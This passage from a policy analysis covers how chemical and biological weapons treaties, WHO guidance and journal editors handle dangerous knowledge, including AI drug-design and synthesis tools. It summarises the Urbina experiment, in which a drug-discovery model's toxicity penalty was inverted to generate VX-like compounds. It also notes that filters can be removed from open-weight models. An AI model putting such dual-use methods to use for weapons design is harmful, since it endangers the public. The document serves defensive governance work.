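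Universities have had to tell their staff how to handle this uncertainty. In Ireland, the University of Limerick's compliance policy (2024) states that academic freedom does not exempt researchers from the export regulations and that each researcher is primarily responsible for obeying them. But if the Haarlem court was right, researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is exempt. A cautious researcher would ask the licensing office about every doubtful paper, which could lead to many requests.

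The NSABB had concluded that funders and laboratories should review research for possible misuse long before a manuscript is finished. A US policy issued in March 2012 required such reviews for federally funded work on certain dangerous germs and toxins. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences advised the Dutch government to create a small permanent board that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. In October 2014 the government declined, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted the decision, van der Bruggen said, partly because both offices belong to the government and so could not give independent advice.

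## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons outright but contains no rule on publication. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty from The Hague, inspects factories and verifies the destruction of old stockpiles, but has no authority over journals or software. Nearly all the rules it applies concern chemicals and what people intend to do with them.

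### A ban defined by purpose

In Article I, each member state promises never to develop, produce, keep, use or hand over chemical weapons, and never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so. The promise resembles Article I of the NPT but is broader, because every member makes it, not only the nuclear powers, and "anyone" includes a terrorist group or a lone chemist. Deliberately giving such people production instructions would plainly be assistance. But the treaty, like the NPT, does not define assistance, so the ban may not cover a government that merely tolerates careless publication.

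Article VII requires each state to use criminal law to impose the same bans on people and companies in its territory and on its citizens abroad. Private dealers like Khan's associates would therefore be committing a crime in any member state that had carried out this duty, but many states have not. In its annual report on its counter-terrorism work, the OPCW (2026) counts 131 states that report having all the basic laws and 36 that have only some. The other 26 have passed none or sent no information.

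The Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks, for example, but it was a chemical weapon when a Syrian air force helicopter dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018.

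The definition covers toxic chemicals that are not on the Convention's lists. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted toxin from a South American frog. Chemists had once studied it as a painkiller but gave up because it was too poisonous. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, who then ran the organisation, explained that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it is natural or synthetic. The definition would also cover a new nerve agent invented by an AI model, even before it was added to the lists.

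This definition works well for judging an attack that has already happened but much less well for finding a weapon in preparation, because inspectors cannot see intentions.

### Schedules and inspections

The Convention bases its routine checks on three published lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin and VX, which have hardly any peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in fairly small amounts. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

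Companies report the chemicals they make or use above certain amounts, their governments pass the reports to the OPCW, and inspectors visit some of the plants. In 2025 inspectors carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were at plants that make organic chemicals not listed in the Convention's schedules, some of which could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias warned that rising costs and security problems might prevent the organisation from completing the 210 inspections planned for 2026.

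The schedules have to be public because a factory manager or customs officer cannot report a chemical without knowing that it is on the list. National export lists, including those based on the Australia Group's, name many of the same substances. Publishing a chemical's name and structure does not reveal how to make it, and the structures of most listed agents had been in textbooks for decades. The Novichok agents were a harder case because governments had treated even their identity as sensitive.

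### The Novichok listing

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992, and Russian authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets, though they dropped the case in 1994. His 2008 memoir included what he said were the agents' structures. Western governments avoided the subject. According to leaked cables, the US State Department told its diplomats in 2009 to stay out of any discussion of the book, much as American officials with clearances must not comment on leaked nuclear secrets. Before the Convention's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

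In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but named it only in a confidential report to member states.

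The Salisbury agent was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but it was not on Schedule 1, so that list's strict limits and reporting duties did not apply. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals, and Russia proposed additions of its own. Listing the chemicals required member states to identify them publicly. The member states adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They were the first additions to the schedules since states had negotiated the treaty.

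The listing officially confirmed that certain structures were worth an attacker's attention, which Mirzayanov's book could not do alone. The harm was probably small, since the book had been on sale for a decade and the new entries describe no method of production. Because of the listing, companies and customs officers learned what to look for, and laboratories and hospitals could prepare openly.

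This reasoning depends heavily on secrecy having already failed. If government scientists, or an AI model working for them, discovered a new agent that no attacker knew of, listing it would reveal its identity and only add controls on a substance nobody was making. The general purpose criterion would ban its use as a weapon anyway. The argument for telling only a few laboratories would then be fairly strong, although the H5N1 affair showed how hard it is to agree on which ones.

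### The promise of exchange

Article XI would also be an obstacle to any attempt to restrict chemical knowledge through the OPCW. In it, members promise each other "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes, and agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty. To promote this exchange, the OPCW ran 37 courses and events on chemical safety and security under Article XI in 2025, for more than 700 people.

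The exchange now includes AI. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes a four-day event organised with China in Shanghai that June for 39 participants from 28 states. Speakers warned that drug-discovery software could also be used to create toxic chemicals. Participants also watched a demonstration of an online AI tool that works out how to make known and unknown compounds. They ended by calling for greater access to AI technologies because they worried about a widening technological divide. At a second workshop, held in Hangzhou in September 2026, a Chinese vice minister offered to help develop AI "public goods" for the chemical weapons ban and to support developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

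The demonstration was not reckless, since chemists use such tools every day. But it suggests that a proposal to restrict them would meet opposition. Many of the states that want access to chemical AI have long complained about the Australia Group, and they would probably see limits on software as another restriction of the same kind.

### What the OPCW keeps secret

The OPCW has its own secrecy rules, set out in the Convention's Confidentiality Annex and in a more detailed policy that member states adopted later. Their main purpose is to protect the countries and companies that the OPCW inspects. An inspector may see a manufacturing process that a chemical company's competitors would pay for, or a military building that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The chemical industry took part in the negotiations and supported inspections partly because it had these protections.

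The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It marks confidential information at one of three levels, according to the damage that disclosure could do to the Convention, a member state or a company:

| Marking | Effect of unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to their interests |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage |

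The state that supplies the information normally chooses the marking. Staff see only what their work requires. The Director-General can discipline staff who leak information, and can also lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. Inspectors analysing a sample at a factory can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode, which compares the results with a library of relevant chemicals and hides everything else in the sample.

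Like the IAEA's example scheme, the three levels grade information by the harm its disclosure could cause. But the IAEA is mostly concerned with thieves and saboteurs, while the OPCW's rules exist largely to stop its own inspectors from disclosing what they learn.

The OPCW does acquire some hazardous information. In January 2026 Syria's new authorities handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages from the old government's chemical weapons programme, which OPCW staff have scanned and are analysing. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the organisation blocked over 17,000 suspicious e-mails, and Arias described some of the attacks as highly tailored attempts to obtain its information. The OPCW can protect any production details in the Syrian papers because its confidentiality markings also cover information whose disclosure could damage the Convention itself. But the markings bind only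 the OPCW and those it shares documents with, so they do not apply when a chemist or an AI model derives the same details independently.

### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

The OPCW relies on persuasion to control the knowledge that chemists produce. In 2015 more than 30 chemists from over 20 countries met in The Hague on a German initiative and wrote a short set of principles known as The Hague Ethical Guidelines. The central principle is that chemistry should benefit people and protect the environment. Others cover education, safety and security, the duty to guard chemicals and equipment against theft and misuse, and the responsibility of senior chemists for what their staff do.

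The guidelines are meant to help universities, companies and professional societies write their own codes of conduct. They are not themselves a code, and they carry no penalties. They influenced the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, which the American Chemical Society helped to produce in 2016.

The guidelines contain no advice on when to withhold a result. One of their principles encourages chemists to exchange scientific and technical information for peaceful purposes, as Article XI does. A chemist with a dangerous finding would learn from the guidelines that misuse matters, but would still have to decide alone whether to publish.

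### The Urbina experiment

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins faced that decision a few years later. They worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked the company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. The two scientists later admitted that they had never really thought about misuse. They decided to try it, and in 2022 published the result with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*.

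The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and other models predict how each would behave in the body. Normally the system rewards a molecule for predicted activity against a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, Urbina and Ekins turned the penalty into a reward and steered the search towards compounds like VX. In less than six hours the program produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. They included VX and other known warfare agents, none of which had been in the training data. Many were new, and the models predicted that some would be more toxic than any known agent.

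The reappearance of VX suggests that the predictions were better than guesswork. But nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so their toxicity is only an estimate, and such models are least reliable for compounds unlike those they were trained on. The researchers also did not check whether a chemist could make the molecules, though they pointed out that software for planning the synthesis was easy to get. A usable weapon must also be stable enough to store and spread, which the experiment did not seriously examine.

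A lack of poisonous molecules has never stopped people from making chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, already knew which agent it wanted and had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, but the sarin it released was still impure. A new molecule would mainly help an attacker who wanted to avoid the schedules or the detectors that look for known agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a weakness in list-based control than of an easier way to make a weapon.

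Urbina and Ekins broke no rule in the Convention, since their purpose was to warn. If someone planning an attack had run the same program, that might have counted as "developing" a chemical weapon under Article I. But OPCW inspectors look for chemicals, so they probably would not have found the result, which would have been a file on a computer.

The four researchers did not publish the 40,000 structures. Their paper, "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", says that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. It suggests that companies offer such models through controlled online access instead of giving out the software freely, and that the drug industry agree on a code of conduct inspired by The Hague Ethical Guidelines.

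### The working group's report

The OPCW took up AI in earnest in 2024, when its Director-General announced a temporary working group on it. The group's 15 members, from 14 countries, met three times in 2025. The group published its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the following March, and agreed all 16 of the report's recommendations by consensus.

The group begins its findings on synthesis planning with the traditional barriers to making a nerve agent, which are tacit knowledge, ingredients and equipment. Planning software works backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and proposes a series of reactions. It is trained on large databases of past experiments, so it can make some of the choices that used to require an experienced chemist. The group concludes that this lowers the technical barrier and saves time, but does not claim that it removes the need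 for ingredients or equipment.

Some companies sell these tools to industrial customers, while others offer them online with little or no check on who uses them. Some of the tools are open source, so anyone can run them on their own computer.

The group also looked at automated laboratories. The report cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one. Self-driving laboratories are still mostly in advanced research centres, but the equipment is becoming more standardised and easier to buy.

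Someone who combined planning software with a remote laboratory could in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without touching any ingredients. The usual warning signs, such as a purchase of unusual chemicals or glassware, would give "only a partial picture". But the laboratory would still have to obtain the ingredients and run the job, and it may be easier to supervise than a private one because it keeps digital records and has staff who can refuse an order.

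Several of the recommendations concern the companies and people who spread this knowledge. One is that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis tools, with special attention to those open to the public without verification, and then try to make these companies aware of the risks. The group adds that listing a vendor would not be an endorsement. However, a published list would help people find vendors that don't verify their users, so the OPCW would have good reason to mark it confidential.

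The group also recommends a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse. Its examples include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive questions, rapid work on new ingredients with no obvious commercial reason, and purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate context. Each of these also describes some honest chemists, particularly in drug discovery, so the indicators would produce false alarms. Only the company running a service can see the queries, and nobody sees them when a person runs an open-source tool offline.

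The group also wants partnerships with AI developers, chemists, journals and publishers. It mentions a 2025 workshop where the US National Academies and editors discussed how to handle papers on computer modelling and generative AI for biological systems. Editors, unlike inspectors, can act before publication. But in 2012 the editors of Science and Nature were willing to cooperate and had nobody to give the withheld details to. The group does not propose in its report that the OPCW take on that job.

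The group also recommends that the OPCW explore AI tools to map chemicals similar to known agents, including new production routes that avoid controlled ingredients. The defensive reason is sound, since the schedules cannot cover a threat that nobody has studied. But the resulting map would be close to a guide for evading the Convention, and leaking it could do more harm than leaking most of the files the OPCW now protects.

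The report recommends monitoring and outreach, but no binding rules on what AI models may answer. It also discusses stronger measures that companies could take, such as checking customers' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release, but the OPCW would only encourage these. The group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that it could contribute to certification standards. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides presenting the report, describes it as a purely scientific and technical assessment that leaves political considerations to the Director-General and member states.

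### What member states have done

Member states could in theory go further by agreeing that a company provides banned assistance if it knowingly lets its model give instructions for producing nerve agents. Article I already bans assistance to anyone, and Article VII already requires member states to apply that ban to companies. They have been slow to take any such step. At the conference of member states in November 2025, Kiyaei and Roul called on behalf of two non-governmental groups for "proactive measures" against AI-driven threats (*Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025).

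The report was already online when the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, met in March 2026, but the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it and the Director-General still had to endorse it. The *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records a briefing on the working group and statements by 18 delegations, but no decision. The advisory board was due to meet next in early May, according to the *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

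The next full conference ran from 23 to 27 November 2026. It is unclear whether states decided anything there about the AI report. They also had older disputes to discuss. *中方敦促日本尽快销毁在华遗弃化学武器* (邵, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes a special meeting at which China pressed Japan to finish destroying the chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China.

The organisation was also short of money. On the first day, its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters). It might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. The working group had recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, building secure AI systems and running new courses for member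 states. The OPCW will probably struggle to fund any of these, since it may be unable to pay for destroying chemical weapons.

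## The Biological Weapons Convention and WHO guidance

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no equivalent of the OPCW. It came into force in 1975, 22 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nearly 190 states now belong to it, but its permanent staff is a four-person support unit in Geneva. Its members have never agreed on how to check one another's compliance, and control of dangerous biological knowledge is mostly left to scientists, funders and journal editors.

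### What Articles III, IV and X require

Article I of the BWC bars members from making or keeping germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The later chemical treaty also bases its ban on purpose.

In Article III, members promise not to transfer such agents, or the weapons and equipment for using them, to "any recipient whatsoever". They also promise not to help "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. The ban on transfers does not mention information, so only the promise not to help covers know-how. Read literally, that promise does not cover advice to a terrorist group or a lone scientist, but members have since agreed at their review conferences that Article III also applies to recipients below the level of the state.

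Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory or anywhere else under its control. Each government decides what is necessary and could reasonably restrict the publication of dangerous methods, but the article does not require this.

Under Article X, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) cites two understandings from past review conferences on how this fits with Article III: states should not use Article III to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes, but they should have effective export controls. In practice, each exporting country decides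 which transfers are peaceful.

In 1986 members also adopted voluntary annual reports, called confidence-building measures, one of which encourages publishing research related to the Convention in journals that other members can read. A state that withholds its research on dangerous viruses may keep the findings from terrorists, but it may also make other governments suspect that it is building a weapon.

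### No inspectors, no science body and no list

The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the BWC, and no inspector had the right to look for it. Members began negotiating a system of inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

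The treaty also has no permanent body of scientists. Under Article XII, members take account of new science at review conferences, which is a slow way to keep up with biology. During the H5N1 dispute, the Convention had no scientific body to advise governments on the two papers.

The treaty's lack of a list of agents is partly a strength. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the ban, like the ban on chemical weapons, covers agents that nobody has discovered yet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) also defends the treaty's definition, but identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness.

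A ban based on purpose, however, has little effect on information. A genome in a public database has no purpose until someone uses it, so officials cannot use the treaty to decide whether it should be there. Governments that want to license biological know-how have to use a list from elsewhere, usually the Australia Group's.

### The working group on strengthening the Convention

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to repair some of these weaknesses and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. The group works by consensus. Its members hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but could not, and that December Russia also blocked the agenda of their annual meeting.

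The group came much closer in 2026. By the end of its August session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure probably overstates how secure the report was. Delegations accept each paragraph only on the assumption that they will accept the whole, so they need not stand by any of it if the report fails. The text not yet agreed also included some of the oldest disputes.

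One dispute is about transfers. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. In August delegations agreed on a paragraph about limits on transfers only after rewriting it to refer to statements from earlier review conferences. Another dispute is whether future checks on compliance should be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several sessions, and in August the United States opposed language on outside donors, the selection of experts and codes of conduct.

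The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) describes a video message in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still had no permanent science body and no way to verify compliance. Even a fully successful session would only have sent recommendations to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

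Some delegates have privately wondered about moving work on the Biological Weapons Convention to another forum. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but doesn't promise scientific exchange. The move would remove one source of deadlock, but developing countries would have little reason to accept a system without that promise, which is the part of the bargain they value most.

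### The proposed science mechanism

The working group's most useful proposal for hazardous information is a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. In the October 2025 draft, it has two standing bodies. Every member state may send one expert to a large Review Group, which makes a first assessment. A Reporting Committee of 25 scientists, serving as individuals, then writes findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people can study narrow questions. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this a hybrid model that balances broad participation with technical work. In August delegations agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year.

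The mechanism would advise on discoveries that pose a significant risk of misuse, on codes of conduct and on how countries govern research. It would have no authority over what anyone publishes. Its independence would also be limited because, under the draft, the review conference would choose the mechanism's broad themes by consensus. Any one member could therefore keep a subject such as AI off the agenda for five years, though some delegations wanted to remove the consensus requirement. Each review conference would also decide whether to keep the mechanism.

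A committee that reports on which new techniques are most dangerous would produce hazardous information. The October 2025 draft deals with this only briefly. Under it, experts should give assurances of confidentiality "as appropriate", and the support unit may post findings online. The OPCW has three grades of secrecy for such material and a policy for handling it. The BWC would need something similar before its scientists could safely discuss details, but the support unit's four staff members could hardly run it. The 2025 draft would have raised their number to at least seven, but by February 2026 delegations had left the figure blank.

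### What delegates have said about AI

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group, opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) quotes him warning of a gap between such capabilities and "our collective ability to understand their governance". But the recommendations on science in the October 2025 draft refer only to "emerging and converging technologies".

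The best-known proposal came from Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the inspection talks in 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening instead of scrutinizing the details.

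Few details followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of the Geneva meetings, describes the American side event that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said only that AI could eventually "possibly support" verification, and did not explain how. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. It could still help them compare the information they already share.

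Outside experts have made more specific suggestions about AI models. In UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), Cassidy Nelson proposes that members make AI and the life sciences the science mechanism's first theme, because developers update models within weeks while diplomats take years. Geoffrey Otim wants a shared safety framework for AI tools that design biological molecules, with common filters and stricter limits on access to riskier tools.

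Nelson also suggests counting cloud computing and credits for the secure use of AI models as assistance under Article X. A scientist in a poorer country could then use a powerful model through its developer's servers, while the developer kept the weights private and could refuse dangerous requests. This seems the most promising of the three ideas, because it gives developing countries something in return for the restriction. They might still object that a foreign company could cut them off at any time, much as they complain about export licences.

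### The WHO framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022. It covers laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and research that others could use to cause harm. WHO can only advise, so governments and institutions can adopt as much or as little of it as they like. The framework's main idea is to spread responsibility over the whole life of a project, so that people consider whether the work is dangerous before it reaches an editor.

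| Stage of research | Who acts | What WHO asks them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any project | Governments | Set rules, name a responsible authority and pay for oversight |
| Funding | Public and private funders | Consider possible misuse when judging proposals, and attach conditions to grants |
| Planning and laboratory work | Scientists and their institutions | Assess risks at the start and again as results come in; train staff and give them a way to raise concerns |
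| Publication | Editors and publishers | Have a procedure for recognising risky manuscripts and weighing how to publish them |

This order makes sense because a funder can ask for a safer experiment, whereas an editor can only decide what to do with a result that already exists. The American board came to the same conclusion in the H5N1 case, after it received two manuscripts too late. But the framework leaves countries to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two careful committees could easily disagree about the same project. Editors who remove a method from a paper also still have no channel for sharing it with scientists who legitimately need it.

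It is unclear how many countries follow the framework. Before it was published, the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from public documents, found that 94 per cent had no national oversight of dual-use research. UNIDIR describes an online tool, since built by WHO, that gives a government or laboratory a risk score and a list of priorities based on its answers to a series of questions. A government that uses the tool learns where its rules are weak but has no duty to fix them. WHO also lost influence over one of the largest funders of this research when the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation.

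In 2003, long before the framework, a group of journal editors, including those of Science and Nature, declared that they would sometimes change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals some years later, fewer than one in ten of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. Few editors ever see such a paper, so many probably saw no need for a policy.

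### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are shorter and aimed at scientists. China had been proposing a model code of conduct to BWC members since 2015. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security then worked with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, to turn the idea into ten principles, published in 2021. Under the guidelines, scientists should obey the law, think about misuse at every stage of their work, and train students to do the same. When publishing, they should weigh the benefits of spreading a result against the harm it might do. The guidelines carry no penalties and serve as a model for institutions to write their own codes.

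The academies' network endorsed the guidelines, but governments have been less willing to do so. Under the October 2025 draft, BWC members would "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model. By August 2026 the proposed verb was "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the whole sentence, even though an American university had helped to write the guidelines. China replied that earlier versions had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Since governments cannot agree on how to refer to voluntary guidelines, they are unlikely to agree soon on binding rules about publication.

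Even full endorsement would be weak evidence of what scientists do. A university can put the ten principles on its website without changing how it reviews experiments, and nobody has shown that laboratories with such a code withhold or redesign risky work more often than those without one. Nelson also notes that the guidelines are written mainly for people who do laboratory work, and recommends that BWC members extend codes of conduct to AI engineers, many of whom have no training in biosecurity.

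### The botulinum sequence

Editors and authors have occasionally restricted information without a government order. In October 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on a bacterium from a baby with botulism, a paralysing illness. Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported that the bacterium produced what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. In their tests, the available antitoxins did not neutralise it effectively.

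Researchers normally deposit the genetic sequence of such a discovery in a public database. The California team consulted several US government agencies and decided to withhold the sequence until a treatment existed. The journal's editors agreed to publish without it. In an editorial, they argued with good reason that an attacker might have used the sequence to make a poison that doctors could not treat, while doctors still learned from the papers that the toxin existed.

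This case was much easier to manage than H5N1. One laboratory held both the bacterium and the sequence, so nobody had to agree on an international system for sharing them. The researchers had also named a condition for release, which the American advisory board had not done in 2011.

The danger that had justified the secrecy turned out to be much smaller than it first seemed. Other government laboratories obtained the bacterium, and the sequence was public by the end of 2014. The sequence showed that the toxin was a hybrid of known types. In 2015 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The secrecy had made it harder for others to find out how dangerous the toxin was.

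Withholding the sequence was still reasonable on the evidence available in 2013. The delay of about a year held back some scientific progress, but if the first tests had been right, nobody could have withdrawn the sequence once it was published. If the team made a mistake, it was being slow to let other qualified laboratories check its results. A withheld finding needs more independent testing than a published one, because most of the people who would normally notice an error cannot see the work.

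### The horsepox paper

The editors of PLOS ONE faced the opposite choice in 2018. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, had made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not thought to be a serious threat to people, and Tonix, the company that paid for the work, hoped to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine. But horsepox is related to the smallpox virus, which was eradicated by 1980 and officially survives in only two laboratories. Critics feared that a published method would help someone recreate the smallpox virus.

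Science and Nature Communications both rejected the paper. The editor at Science told the authors that it did not offer enough new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review. PLOS ONE sent it to its publisher's dual-use committee, which decided that the benefits, including possible better vaccines, outweighed the risk, and that the paper added little to what specialists already knew. The journal published it in full that January.

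The committee was right that the basic idea was no longer secret. Evans had described the work to a WHO committee in 2016, and newspapers had reported it in 2017. Virologists had also been making smaller viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002. But knowing that something is possible is different from having a tested account of how to do it. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, argued that the paper made smallpox easier to recreate and that the case for a new vaccine was weak.

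So far, the evidence on the benefits favors the critics. US regulators approved a different, safer smallpox vaccine in 2019, while the horsepox-based one was still in early development several years later. Nobody can say who was right about the risks. There is no public sign that anyone has misused the paper, but a few years without a known incident are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. The committee could have preserved most of the benefit by asking the authors to publish the vaccine results and leave out much of the method, as the botulinum team had left out its sequence.

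Two journals rejected the horsepox paper, but a third accepted it. When many people can each release something, the one who worries least about the danger decides for everyone, a problem Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. A stricter policy at one journal mainly sends authors to another journal or to a preprint server, where they can post a manuscript before an editor reviews it.

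## Restricting biological data used to train AI

When virologists publish a paper, they usually also put their data in a public database, and developers train biological AI models on those databases. Users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous data before developers train models on it. Restricting data is more familiar than restricting a model's answers because a dataset, like a document, has a keeper who can label it and check who wants a copy.

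Filtering, in which a developer leaves dangerous material out of its own training set, affects only that developer's models. Laboratories and database operators can instead limit who gets the material, which affects every developer.

Many biological models are much smaller than a chatbot and learn from genetic sequences instead of text. A protein language model, for example, trains by guessing hidden parts of protein sequences. It can then estimate how a mutation would change a protein, which helps people design drugs but might also help them design a more dangerous virus. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that only 1.4 per cent of biological models other than large language models had any safeguards. Two of the exceptions are ESM3-open, whose developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data, and Evo 2, which was trained on about 9 trillion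 letters of DNA. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants.

### Five levels of data

In 2025, more than 100 researchers called for data controls at a meeting held 50 years after the Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering. In February 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), each adding to the security measures of the one before.

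| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed | Download logs and limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of each user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Only people with a verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks in the data |
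| BDL-3 | How well viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Approval for each use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential worse than the known natural strains | Screening in advance | As for BDL-3, with facial recognition and a full record of where data came from |

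The top levels mostly cover functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or a mutation does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these data matter most because cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to work out from a genetic sequence alone how easily a virus will spread. The H5N1 mutations that Fouchier's team found would probably have been at BDL-4 under this scheme.

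Researchers using data at the two highest levels would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, on machines with no incoming internet connection, and staff would check the results before anything leaves. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would stay inside. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England, but they do not use such environments for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

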